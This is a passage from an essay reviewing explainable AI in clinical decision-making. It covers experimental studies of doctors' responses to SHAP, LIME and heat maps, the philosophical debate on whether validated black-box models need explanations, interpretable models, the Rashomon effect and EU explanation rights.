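| *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* | 63 surgeons and physicians | Result alone, with SHAP, with SHAP and interpretation | Weight of advice about 0.50, 0.61 and 0.73 |
| Laxar and colleagues | 32 physicians | Advice with and without a random graphic | Weight of advice 0.31 and 0.35, not significant |
| Amarasinghe and colleagues | 3 fraud analysts | Score alone, three attribution methods, two placebos | No significant gain over the score, and two methods were slower |
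| Nicolson and colleagues | 10 ultrasound clinicians | Estimate with and without matched image regions | Error 14.3 and 15.7 days, not significant |
| *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* | 76 dermatologists | Prediction with and without expert-style explanation | Balanced accuracy 82.7% and 79.9%, significant |
| Xu and colleagues, physicians | 153 physicians | Four forms of presentation | Bare prediction ahead of text by 8.1 points, not significant |
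| Xu and colleagues, laypeople | 623 laypeople | Four forms of presentation | Text did more harm than a bare prediction when wrong, significant |

Two findings about experts are reasonably well supported. Adding a clinical interpretation makes doctors accept more advice, and adding an expert-style explanation made dermatologists slightly more accurate. Both findings come from comparing an explanation with less explanation or none, so neither shows that one form of explanation works better than another when both contain the same information.

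When experts saw different forms of explanation, the form mostly made little difference. The fraud analysts' results were indistinguishable across LIME, TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter, as were the primary care physicians' results with text and with the bare prediction. The radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' study did better with step-by-step reasoning than with a list, but the step-by-step advice was itself better. The main exception is the small heartbeat-tracing experiment, in which participants accepted fewer wrong predictions when shown similar cases than when shown LIME highlights.

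Some apparent differences between explanation methods may come from whether the explanation is text or a chart. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) compared SHAP with Occlusion-1, a simpler attribution method, among medical students and members of the public. Participants said they understood and trusted Occlusion-1 more. But when the researchers took format into account, Occlusion-1 had an advantage only when it was presented as text and SHAP as a chart, so much of the preference was probably for text. Barbu and colleagues kept the explanations the same and compared a chat window with a dashboard. Their participants liked different things about each, but with five people, the study could have detected only a very large difference in performance.

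Small samples are a general problem. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2025) reviewed 31 studies of explanations in clinical decision support and found that most tested post-hoc methods such as SHAP and Grad-CAM, typically on a small scale. Data on how experts respond to wrong advice are even scarcer, because a realistic system rarely gives wrong advice. If experts reject 60% of wrong advice with one form of explanation and 70% with another, researchers would need about 350 decisions on wrong advice for each form to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% threshold. They would need more if one person's decisions tend to resemble each other. At two or three such decisions per person, 350 decisions would take about 140 physicians for each form, whereas Xu and colleagues had 153 physicians across all four forms.

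## Whether a validated system needs to explain itself

Explanations have affected experts' decisions so unevenly that a hospital might ask whether a model that has passed its trials needs to give any. Doctors act on blood tests without asking how the laboratory's machine works, and they could treat the pneumonia score the same way. Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, names the two main answers. On the Validation View, a doctor is justified in using a black-box model's output once the model has met the standards of safety and reliability that apply to drugs and medical devices. On the Explanation View, the doctor must have a post-hoc explanation of why the model produced that output. Both views could be wrong, because validation might leave out something important that a post-hoc explanation doesn't supply either.

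### The argument from drugs

The case for validation compares models with drugs:

1. Doctors are justified in prescribing some drugs although nobody knows how they work.
2. The justification comes from trials which show that the drugs help patients.
3. Trials can provide the same kind of evidence about a black-box model.
4. Current explanations of single outputs are too unreliable to add to that evidence.
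5. Doctors are therefore justified in using a validated model without an explanation.

In *The Allure of Simplicity* (2023), Grote credits the philosopher Alex John London with first stating this position, in 2019. Holm also finds it in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), where Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam call for thorough validation in as many different populations as possible.

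The history of medicine supports the comparison. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they are still not sure why lithium steadies patients' moods. Convincing explanations, on the other hand, have led doctors to harm patients. Surgeons used to treat breast cancer by removing the whole breast and the muscle beneath it, because in theory taking more tissue would stop the cancer from returning. Trials eventually showed that less drastic operations worked just as well.

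Evidence also supports the complaint about current explanations. Holm notes that when a heat map marks part of a scan, doctors tend to assume that the model relied on the same feature they see there. Grote adds that when researchers repeated the randomisation test on models for medical diagnosis, heat maps again often failed to reflect what the model had learned. But this evidence concerns only present methods, so it can't show that a doctor would have no use for a reliable explanation.

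In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) argue more generally that an explanation of a black box usually comes from a second algorithm that is just as opaque as the first, so the doctor has no better reason to believe it. This goes too far, because the weighted sum that LIME fits is short enough to work out by hand, and anyone with access to both can compare its outputs with the model's. Their argument does show that an explanation method needs its own validation.

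Durán and Jongsma offer four signs that an algorithm is reliable, as an alternative to transparency: tests against known solutions and real data, checks that its results don't depend on an arbitrary feature of its design, a record of its successes and failures in use, and expert judgement. They say their approach doesn't require transparency, but later call transparency "necessary, although not sufficient" for establishing reliability, which is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. Grote mainly criticises them for setting no minimum standard. Their formal definition only requires a reliable system to be more likely than an unreliable one to give trustworthy results, so a slight improvement on a poor model could count as reliable.

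Durán and Jongsma also stop short of the argument's conclusion. They think reliability justifies a doctor in believing an output but not yet in acting on it. In their example, an algorithm detects that a premature baby has a raised risk of a dangerous infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once. Others would wait for symptoms, because antibiotics have side effects. Both groups believe the prediction and put safety first, so doctors can't decide what to do from the prediction alone.

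### A patient the trial left out

Suppose the trial of the hospital's model excluded pregnant patients. If a woman who is seven months pregnant arrives with pneumonia, her doctor can't assume that the trial's results apply to her.

The same problem arises with drugs. Doctors sometimes give pregnant women drugs that no trial has tested in pregnancy, relying on whatever they know about the drug's mechanism, such as whether it crosses the placenta. Their reasoning may be wrong, but even partial knowledge of the mechanism lets them reason about an untested patient, which a score of 67 alone does not. Not knowing the mechanism is therefore a more serious problem when a patient differs from those in the trial.

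Including a few pregnant women in the trial would help less than it seems. If 20 of 1,000 participants were pregnant, the model could be wrong about ten of them and still be right about 90% of participants overall. Even if it made no mistakes with those 20, its true error rate in pregnancy could be nearly 14%, since a model with that error rate would get all 20 right about 5% of the time (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). Grote similarly argues that good average performance doesn't guarantee a reliable answer for any individual patient.

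A model is also more sensitive than a drug to where people use it. Grote describes a system that detected eye disease in people with diabetes better than specialists did during development. At a hospital in Thailand, the system could not grade many of the photographs because the lighting was poor. In another study Grote cites, many models that seemed to diagnose COVID-19 accurately from chest X-rays were relying on text printed on the image or the position of the patient's shoulders. These failures weaken the claim that one trial can validate a model as it can a drug, though they are also a reason to run more trials.

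Doctors who prescribe lithium can also watch the patient's mood and blood levels and stop the drug if it isn't working. One patient's outcome doesn't show that a model's score was wrong, because even if the model is accurate, some patients with a score of 20 will die and some with a score of 67 will survive. A doctor would need to see many similar patients to notice that the model was failing.

An attribution chart might give a doctor a specific reason to think a pregnant patient's score is too high. A healthy woman's heart beats faster in late pregnancy, and if a fuller version of the model added points for a fast pulse, the chart might show this. A chart with nothing odd on it would not be reassuring, because the theorems about attribution show how little can follow from a single number. The doctor would learn more from a one-line notice on the screen that nobody had tested the model in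 pregnancy. The FDA's guidance already asks developers to describe the patient population.

A strict defender of validation would agree and say the hospital shouldn't use the model for this patient. The same defender could say the asthma model failed because nobody had validated it for the decision that mattered, whom to send home. This position is consistent, but it requires someone to notice which patients and decisions fall outside the validated use. In the asthma case, people noticed because they could read a model.

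### Reasons a doctor can pass on

Holm's reply begins with evidence-based medicine, the movement that gave randomised trials their high standing. It asks doctors to combine the best research with their own expertise and the patient's values, and to give patients the information they need for an informed choice. In shared decision-making, doctor and patient discuss the options together. Holm takes an example from the philosophers Bjerring and Busch, in which an opaque system ranks treatments for a woman with breast cancer and recommends removing both breasts. Her doctor can tell her that the system is very accurate and list the side effects, but can't explain why this operation should give better results than a smaller one.

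Holm concludes that a doctor may sometimes rely on a system just because it has been accurate, but that something more than accuracy seems necessary where shared decision-making applies.

The example is more persuasive about the need for reasons than about where they should come from. The woman needs to know what is likely to happen to her after each operation, how certain that is, and whether the evidence comes from women like her. An attribution chart provides none of this information, but published trials might. Durán and Jongsma say doctors need to be able to explain the implications of the recommended treatments, not the algorithm. Grote thinks explanations of single outputs would overburden patients, who would do better with general information about the model from a consent form or their doctor.

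One part of Holm's case does support explaining the model. Suppose the recommendation depends on an entry saying that the woman's mother and sister both had breast cancer. If she knew this, she could say that the entry was wrong, or that the sister was adopted. No trial could have found that error, and a general description of the model wouldn't reveal it either. She would also want to know what the ranking is meant to achieve. Durán and Jongsma discuss the worry that a system may rank treatments by survival time when a patient cares more about avoiding suffering. They recommend showing several suitable treatments with their risks, which a developer can do without opening the black box.

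Holm also argues that no output alone can determine a decision, because the decision depends on what the patient values. This is true even of an output with a perfect explanation. Durán and Jongsma accept the point and still defend black boxes, so it doesn't favour the Explanation View.

### Models simple enough to read

Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions, people should use models they can read instead of trusting a black box or explaining it afterwards. Such a model is its own explanation, so the explanation can't misdescribe the calculation. In the case of the pregnant patient, a table of points would show the doctor that a fast pulse adds 8 and that pregnancy isn't included. The doctor would then know which part of the score to doubt, but not what the correct score would be.

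Grote separates a strong version of this proposal from a moderate one. The strong version uses only simple designs, such as short decision trees. Grote doubts that this is feasible across medicine, because nearly all recent breakthroughs have come from deep neural networks. The moderate version builds readable parts into a neural network. Grote's example is a mammogram system that compares cases much as radiologists do. Grote considers this the most promising approach to opacity in medicine. However, as with prototype models, people often can't see why the network treats two images as alike.

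The two sides disagree about accuracy partly because they have different kinds of data in mind. Rudin's claim that readable models perform about as well as opaque ones is strongest for tables of meaningful measurements. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, agrees that a readable model is preferable wherever it is about as accurate, but reports that many developers find neural networks significantly better at tasks such as recognising images and translating text. Each side's examples leave open which models are more accurate on the other kind of data.

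If a readable model is less accurate than a black box, a hospital can calculate how many errors its doctors would have to correct to make up the difference. Suppose the black box is right for 90% of 10,000 patients and the readable model for 88%. The black box makes 1,000 errors and the readable model 1,200. If doctors corrected none of the black box's errors, they would have to correct more than 200 of the readable model's, or over one in six, without changing any of its correct answers. They may not manage this. Grote cites research in which people had trouble noticing glitches even in quite simple models, because there was too much information to take in. A readable model may be more useful to the developers and senior doctors who review it once, with time to spare, than to a doctor on a night shift.

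### Whether an explanation must be true of the model

Rudin's objection to post-hoc explanations assumes that an explanation has to be true of what it explains. In *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Páez accepts that philosophers of science have traditionally required this, under the name "factivity". Without it, the theory that burning releases a substance called phlogiston would count as an explanation of fire. But Páez argues that nobody can meet the requirement for a black box, since knowing a network's structure and all its weights doesn't reveal why it made a particular decision. He would give up explanation in this strict sense and aim for understanding, which can come from things that are not literally true. For example, a subway map distorts the distances and the routes of the tunnels, yet passengers understand the subway better from it than from an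 accurate survey.

The claim that true explanations are impossible seems too strong. Páez points to the randomness in how developers select data and train a network, but a typical finished network always returns the same score for the same record. "With a normal lactate entry, this patient would have scored 27" is then a true statement about the model, and anyone can check it by running the model. Páez replies to such examples that trying different inputs gives only weak generalisations, and that real understanding requires some grasp of how the model works as a whole. Páez is right about understanding the model, but the statement about this patient is still true.

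Páez thinks a simplified model of a black box can help even if it is partly false, but it should fit the black box closely enough for the purpose, show where it stops fitting, and be understandable to its intended user. He notes that a review of such methods found no experiments on how long people need to understand one of these models, and that time matters a good deal in a hospital.

The best objection comes from the philosopher Duncan Pritchard, whom Páez discusses. If faulty wiring burned down someone's house but they believe vandals did it, they don't understand why it burned down. Páez answers with the example of an engineer who uses Newton's physics to work out why a bridge collapsed. Newton's theory is strictly false, but the engineer surely understands the collapse.

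Both examples are convincing, but Newton's theory is very nearly right about the forces on a bridge, whereas the story about vandals names the wrong cause. An explanation that rounds lactate's contribution from 31 points to 30 is nearly right, like the engineer's. One that credits lactate with points that came from a ward code names the wrong cause, like the story about vandals, however well the doctor feels they have understood it. Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, treats lack of truth as one of two threats to the objectivity of explanations. The other is letting the audience decide what counts as an explanation. Räz doubts that either can be avoided completely, so the practical question is which departures from the truth a reader can tolerate.

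Fleisher's answer is to compare post-hoc explanations with idealised scientific models. The ideal gas law relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas as if its molecules took up almost no space and did not attract one another. No such molecules exist, but students who learn the law understand gases better than they did before. Fleisher argues that LIME misrepresents a neural network in the same helpful ways:

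- **Simplification:** it replaces the network with a sum that a person could calculate.
- **Flagging:** it sets some inputs to zero to show that they make no important difference.
- **Focus:** it leaves out some real influences, such as the effects of very large changes, so that the reader can see the ones of interest.

If this is right, an explanation can differ from the network's calculation, and sometimes disagree with its outputs, without being a mere rationalisation. Holm uses the same comparison to defend the Explanation View.

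The comparison between LIME and the gas law is weakest on flagging, which is how a model signals that a factor it leaves out doesn't matter. Fleisher says that the gas law can set molecular interaction to zero because the value is flagrantly false. Everyone who uses the law knows that molecules interact, so they take the zero to mean that the interaction is too small to matter. A doctor who sees a zero next to asthma on a chart lacks this background knowledge and can't tell whether asthma makes no difference, its effects cancelled out, or the method missed it. Physicists also know roughly when the gas law stops working, while a doctor rarely knows how far LIME's fit extends beyond the current patient.

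Fleisher concedes that LIME and SHAP can identify different features as most important, that some methods are easy to manipulate, and that successful uses may currently be rare. He claims that nothing rules out success in principle. He would judge explanations as scientists judge models, by how well they fit and predict. Developers can do this more easily than physicists, because they can rerun the network as often as they like and see which explanation predicts its behaviour.

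In *Explaining machine learning decisions*, Zerilli (2020) defends explanations that give less detail about the network's calculations. Officials and others who make serious decisions usually explain them in terms of beliefs and aims, and they aren't expected to describe their brain activity. Zerilli argues that a similar explanation will often be enough to assess whether an automated decision is justified, provided it can track the system's behaviour. On this view, "It recommended intensive care because the patient is short of oxygen" would be acceptable if the system generally recommended intensive care for patients who were short of oxygen and not for others. Zerilli accepts that some situations call for a deeper explanation.

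Fleisher makes the best objection, though not in reply to Zerilli. If a bank tells an applicant that it refused a loan because of low income, but something else drove the decision, the bank has not given the applicant the explanation they were owed, even if low income would have been a good reason to refuse. Zerilli's condition about tracking behaviour partly answers this, because an invented reason will usually fail to predict other decisions. But whether anyone notices the failure depends on which decisions they check. If nearly all the patients on one ward are short of oxygen, an explanation that mentions oxygen will track a model that relies on the ward code, until the hospital moves a patient with healthy lungs to that ward.

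The comparison with human decision-makers is also weaker than it first appears. Doctors can't inspect their colleagues' brains, and Zerilli and others, cited by Durán and Jongsma, argue that it would be unfair to demand more of machines. Günther and Kasirzadeh reply, as Grote notes, that faults in a technical system come from people's design choices, and someone has to be able to examine the system to correct those faults.

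### When the answer is certain

Even when a computer has checked a proof and the answer is not in doubt, mathematicians still want an explanation. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long computers must take to solve a certain logic problem. Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that the result came with a computer-checked proof, and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days, although nobody needed them to know that the hypothesis was false. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, now requires a video of an author explaining each paper submitted for 2027. Its programme committee says in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Mathematicians want an explanation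 they can follow because they hope to use the ideas elsewhere. A doctor may want one for the same reason, but also has to ask whether a pneumonia score is right, because no trial can make it as certain as a checked proof.

### What European law requires

European law gives people affected by automated decisions some rights to an explanation, whether or not the system is accurate. Under the GDPR, they can ask for meaningful information about the logic of decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have serious effects. The Court of Justice's ruling on the Austrian telephone contract set out how understandable that information must be. The court had held in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that calculating a score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. A similar argument might apply to a hospital score that doctors almost always follow, but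 both cases were about credit.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to a clear explanation of the part a high-risk system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers the uses listed in one annex, which include credit scoring and the triage of emergency patients. It does not cover the many other medical systems that count as high-risk only because they are regulated medical devices. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026, though the EU has since moved to postpone the main duties for high-risk systems. Neither law specifies whether an explanation for a doctor should contain an attribution, similar cases, cited studies or a causal account.

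## Limits that apply to every form of explanation

Experts tend to judge any form of explanation by what they already believe. Even a faithful explanation of a score describes only one case and one model, and it has to leave things out to be readable.

### Agreement with what experts believe

Experts who accept only familiar reasons will approve a model that makes the same mistakes they do and reject one that is correct for reasons they don't recognize. For example, the surgeons who once removed the muscle beneath the breast to treat cancer would have approved of a model that recommended the operation for the same reasons they did.

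*Is Ignorance Bliss?* (Han, Ektefaie and colleagues, 2023) tested how much such agreement counts by asking 22 doctors and 22 computer science students whether they would recommend models that distinguish pneumonia from a collapsed lung on chest X-rays. For each model, participants saw one X-ray with an explanation that coloured either the medically relevant part of the image or an irrelevant part. They also saw a score for how faithful the explanation was to the model, which was either very high (such as 0.95) or very low (such as 0.05). The researchers had invented the models and explanations, and told participants that every model was 97% accurate.

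Participants answered on a scale from −2 (reject) to +2 (recommend). Among doctors who had diagnosed all four X-rays correctly, colouring the relevant part raised the rating by 1.8 points when the explanation was faithful. That is reasonable, since a faithful explanation can warn doctors that a model is using the wrong part of the lung. But colouring the relevant part also raised the rating by 1.1 points when the explanation was unfaithful, even though the colours then showed almost nothing about the model, so where they appeared was no reason to recommend it. Faithfulness raised doctors' ratings by 0.8 points when the coloured part was relevant and 0.1 when it wasn't, and neither difference was statistically significant.

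This effect doesn't require medical training. Students who had just learned to tell male from female monarch butterflies also showed it (1.5 and 1.1 points), while doctors who hadn't taken the lesson did not. Han and colleagues also conclude that laypeople rely on faithfulness, but only one of their four comparisons gives statistically significant support for this.

Doctors can also expect an explanation to do something it isn't meant to do. In *Visual explanations for polyp detection*, Hicks, Storås and colleagues (2024) showed 54 medical professionals images of the bowel with two kinds of heat map, Grad-CAM and SHAP, for a model that detects polyps (growths that can become cancerous). Thirty thought that only Grad-CAM would be useful in practice, and three chose only SHAP. One participant liked Grad-CAM because "the red part is mostly in the same spot as the lesion". Hicks and colleagues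 object that the maps are meant to show why the model made its prediction, not where the polyp is. If a model recognised polyps by a change in the surrounding tissue, a faithful map would colour that tissue, and these doctors would probably like it less.

Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, interviewed 14 Australian intensive care doctors and nurses about a system that warns when a patient is about to deteriorate. Twelve said that agreement with their own thinking encouraged trust. One senior doctor preferred one method's list of factors to another's because "it fits with my ground truth". The clinicians were not very worried that two explanation methods gave different reasons for the same alert, as long as the alert was accurate. That is a sensible priority, but they saw only correct alerts, so the study can't show whether a familiar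 reason would make a false alarm more convincing.

The best defence of expert judgement is that experts know a great deal, which is how they exposed the asthma problem. One of the doctors in the polyp study doubted the program because the red area was not on the polyp, and may have been right. Most reasons that seem strange to experts probably are faults, such as relying on the snow behind a wolf or a word in a message header. An expert's surprise is therefore a good reason to investigate a model, but an expert finding the model's reasons familiar is a much weaker reason to stop, because a wrong model may use familiar reasons too.

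### One good explanation and the error rate

The doctors in the X-ray experiment had been told that every model was 97% accurate, yet a single explained image changed whether they would recommend a model. An expert can learn little from a single case about how often a system is wrong, even when the explanation is excellent.

Suppose two systems advise on which pneumonia patients need intensive care. They make exactly the same calculation for patients without asthma, but system B subtracts far too many points for asthma:

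| | Patients | Mistakes by system A | Mistakes by system B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without asthma | 800 | 40 | 40 |
| With asthma | 200 | 10 | 100 |
| **All** | **1,000** | **50 (5%)** | **140 (14%)** |

For a patient without asthma, an accurate feature attribution, counterfactual or full trace of the calculation would be identical for both systems, and the same guideline would support both recommendations. A doctor could not tell from any of these explanations that one system makes almost three times as many mistakes as the other.

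Choosing the patient at random helps only slightly. Suppose the doctor thinks the hospital is equally likely to have bought A or B, and then sees one piece of advice that is correct and well explained. If both systems explain their correct advice equally well, the chance that the hospital has A rises from 50% to about 52% (0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.86)). After 20 patients, the doctor would expect one mistake from A and about three from B, a difference that could easily be luck. After 500 patients, the expected numbers are 25 and 70, but by then the doctor is doing validation, which requires knowing what happened to the patients more than why the system gave its advice.

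Eleven of the 14 intensive care clinicians seemed to understand this, saying their trust would depend on repeated use, consistent performance and how patients fared. But a doctor who sees two such alerts a week would need almost five years to see 500, and the hospital may have updated the system several times by then.

One case can still prove that a fault exists. If an accurate explanation shows that system B subtracted 40 points for asthma, the doctor doesn't need 500 patients to justify reporting the fault. The doctor can also use the explanation to decide what to check next, such as the error rate among patients with asthma. But the explanation does not contain that rate. Even someone who can read the whole model has to compare its advice with patients' outcomes to find out how often the advice is wrong.

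### Equally accurate models with different reasons

Knowing the error rate doesn't settle which reasons are the right ones, because models that use different information can be equally accurate. Suppose a hospital has records of 100 patients:

| Findings | Patients | Died | Model L predicts | Model O predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High lactate and low oxygen | 40 | 32 | Death | Death |
| High lactate only | 10 | 5 | Death | Survival |
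| Low oxygen only | 10 | 5 | Survival | Death |
| Neither | 40 | 4 | Survival | Survival |

Model L uses only lactate and model O uses only oxygen. Each is wrong about 22 patients, so both are 78% accurate. Both models predict death for a patient with both findings, but a faithful explanation would mention only lactate for L and only oxygen for O.

Changing the form of explanation doesn't help. A counterfactual for L would show that the prediction depends on lactate, a search for similar cases based on L's calculation would find other patients with high lactate, and a supporting citation would be to a study of lactate. All of this could be true and well documented without showing that lactate, rather than oxygen, was the reason this patient was in danger.

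The statistician Leo Breiman called the existence of many such models the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. He imagined two statisticians who fit different models to the same data and reach different conclusions about how nature works (*Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, 2025).

The models can give different predictions for the same patient, as well as different reasons. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained 50 copies of each of several networks on five kinds of medical image. The copies differed only in the random numbers that set the starting weights of the last layer. Statistical tests could distinguish only two of the 1,000 copies in the main experiments from the best in their group. Yet the share of images on which the 50 copies were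 not unanimous ranged from 1.2% for one network on blood cells to 50% for another on breast ultrasound.

The 50% figure needs some caution because an image counted even if only one of the 50 copies disagreed. On breast ultrasound, the accuracy of one network's copies also varied by up to 16 percentage points, so some may really have been worse than others, and the test set may have been too small to show it. But a hospital choosing a model from the same test results would have the same difficulty telling them apart.

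In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) directly compared networks' reasons for their answers. They trained groups of 100 networks on five standard non-medical datasets and compared feature attributions only where two networks with similar accuracy gave the same answer. The most important features often differed. On tabular data, they usually differed most when the networks had started from different random weights. Apicella and colleagues caution that different attributions do not prove that two networks work differently inside, a fair warning given the problems with attribution methods.

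*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) argues, however, that the practical danger can be smaller than it sounds. Among readable models that predict whether prisoners will reoffend, those with similar accuracy agreed about individuals much more often than the theoretical worst case would suggest, even when they gave different weights to the same information. Where the models disagreed, the researchers found that assigning each prisoner the lowest predicted risk worked well.

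This reassures a prisoner who worries that the prediction was due to chance, but it does not help someone who wants to know why people reoffend, because models with different weights can agree on every prediction. In the pneumonia example, L and O agree on 80 of the 100 patients, but for half of those they predict death for different reasons.

A hospital can train many models and, as Apicella and colleagues recommend, report how often each feature is among the most important. A doctor who learns that lactate ranked first in half the models and oxygen in the other half will be less tempted to treat either as the cause. Lockfisch and colleagues suggest letting a group of models give a diagnosis only when enough of them agree, and sending other cases to a doctor. This catches arbitrary predictions, but not mistakes that all the models share.

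Having several equally accurate models can also be an advantage, because the hospital can pick one that doctors can read, or one that relies on something they can treat. Most doctors would choose O over L because a lack of oxygen harms the patient, while lactate is mainly a sign of that lack. They would be relying on physiology to choose, though, since the two models are equally accurate.

### What a short account leaves out

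A doctor might have a minute to read an explanation of a network with millions of parameters. An explanation that short has to leave out most of the calculation, and what it can safely leave out depends on what the doctor wants to do.

The formula behind our pneumonia patient's score of 67 is simple enough to show this. A natural summary of that score is "high because of lactate and oxygen":

- To check for a mistake in the record, this is enough. The doctor knows which two laboratory values to verify.
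- To predict the score if only the oxygen reading returned to normal, it is not enough. A doctor who knew only that low oxygen adds 20 points would expect 47, but the score would be 27, because the extra 20 points for having both findings would go too.
- To decide whether the model is safe for choosing whom to send home, the summary leaves out the most important thing. Asthma has the smallest effect on the score, so it is the first thing a summary would drop, but the minus sign in front of it is the dangerous fault.

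Ranking inputs by size and showing the top few is therefore a poor general rule. Software could let readers ask for more detail, as MYCIN did, but someone who has never heard of the asthma problem has no particular reason to ask for the full list. Clinicians' wishes also conflict. In the intensive care interviews, seven wanted explanations that were simple, short and optional, while nine wanted information beyond vital signs, such as the patient's history and other illnesses.

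Making an explanation more faithful doesn't necessarily make up for what it omits. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, asked 200 online participants to predict how a simulated AI would classify wavy lines. Each line wandered at random, but one short stretch contained an added peak or valley that determined the class. A heat map coloured the stretch that the AI supposedly used. For some participants it was in exactly the right place, and for others it overlapped the right place by only 85%, 70% or 55%. After 20 practice lines with feedback, everyone predicted the class of 20 more:

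| Overlap with the right place | Correct predictions | Participants who could name the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would give 50%. Faithfulness mattered, since people did better with a perfectly placed map than with one that overlapped by 70% or 55%. But the drop from 70% to 55% made no meaningful difference, and the comparison of 100% with 85% was inconclusive. A developer who improves a method's faithfulness score by a few points can't assume that users will understand the model better.

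More surprisingly, 28 of the 51 people who saw the perfectly placed map got fewer than 16 of the 20 predictions right. The map showed them where to look, but not that they should check whether the line went up or down there. Someone who already knew the rule would have needed only the location. This may be why a heat map that is useful to a cardiologist can be useless to a patient, although the experiment did not test experts.

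Participants also judged their own understanding poorly. With the 55% map, 37% of them agreed that they understood how the AI worked, though their predictions were barely better than guesses. With the perfect map, 59% agreed. Psychologists have found similar overconfidence about everyday objects such as zips, which people tend to think they understand until someone asks them to explain how they work.

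Every group in the experiment saw some kind of map, so the results can't show whether a badly placed map is worse than none. The task also didn't let people use knowledge of the subject. A doctor might notice that a coloured area is slightly out of place and correct for it, or might be misled because the wrong area also looks medically plausible. For now, the safest way to find out whether an explanation leaves out too much is to have its intended readers use it for a task, such as predicting the model's next answer, and check whether they succeed.

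### Testing reasons that experts do not recognise

Judging explanations by expert opinion becomes harder to defend when the system is better at the task than the expert. GPT-4 has already outperformed the radiologists it advised, and the ultrasound model outperformed the clinicians.

Suppose a doctor answers a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time, a system does so 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. They will disagree about 26% of patients, and the system will be right in 69% of those disagreements (0.18 ÷ 0.26). Overruling the system whenever its reasons look strange will improve on always following it only if strange reasons are more than 2.25 times as common when the system is wrong as when it is right (0.18 ÷ 0.08). That could well be true, and a hospital could check by reviewing past disagreements whose outcomes are known. Without such a check, an expert who rejects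 strange reasons may be making decisions worse.

A system can sometimes be checked against a standard other than expert opinion. Radiologists usually grade arthritis of the knee on a decades-old scale based on studies of white British patients. Researchers trained a neural network to predict patients' own pain ratings from their X-rays. Its predictions accounted for several times as much of the difference in pain between Black and other patients as the radiologists' grades did. The researchers could not tell which features of the knee the network was using, so no radiologist could have approved its reasons. The patients' ratings still showed that it had found something the standard grades missed.

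A more ambitious approach is to extract the unfamiliar reason and test it separately. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* describes an attempt to do this with Pleiades, a large model that helps to detect Alzheimer's disease from DNA fragments in the blood. The nine internal features that accounted for most of the model's performance were all strongly correlated with fragment length. The researchers had expected the model to rely mainly on methylation, a chemical marking of DNA that earlier studies had linked to the disease.

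An expert who trusted only known signs of Alzheimer's might have dismissed this as a fault. The researchers instead built a much simpler model from 11 measurements of fragment length, using data from 81 people, and tested it on 25 people from a different study. Its AUC was 0.78, compared with 0.55 for a similar model based on methylation and 0.5 for guessing.

The new data made the idea more credible, because an accident in one laboratory's sample collection would be less likely to recur in another study. But with 25 people, the 95% confidence interval is 0.56 to 0.95 for fragment length and 0.29 to 0.79 for methylation. These overlap so much that fragment length may not be the better sign. The simple model also shows only that fragment length can predict the disease. To test whether Pleiades relies on it, researchers would have to change the lengths in its input and see whether the predictions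 change.

Goodfire acknowledges that fragment length could reflect the disease or an artefact of data collection, and that establishing a biological mechanism would take experiments. Researchers could split blood samples from the same people, handle the portions differently and see whether the lengths change. If they don't, researchers would still need to find out why the fragments differ. The fragments might be a by-product of dying cells. In that case, their length could help doctors detect the disease, but changing it would not treat anyone, just as changing lactate would not treat the pneumonia patient.
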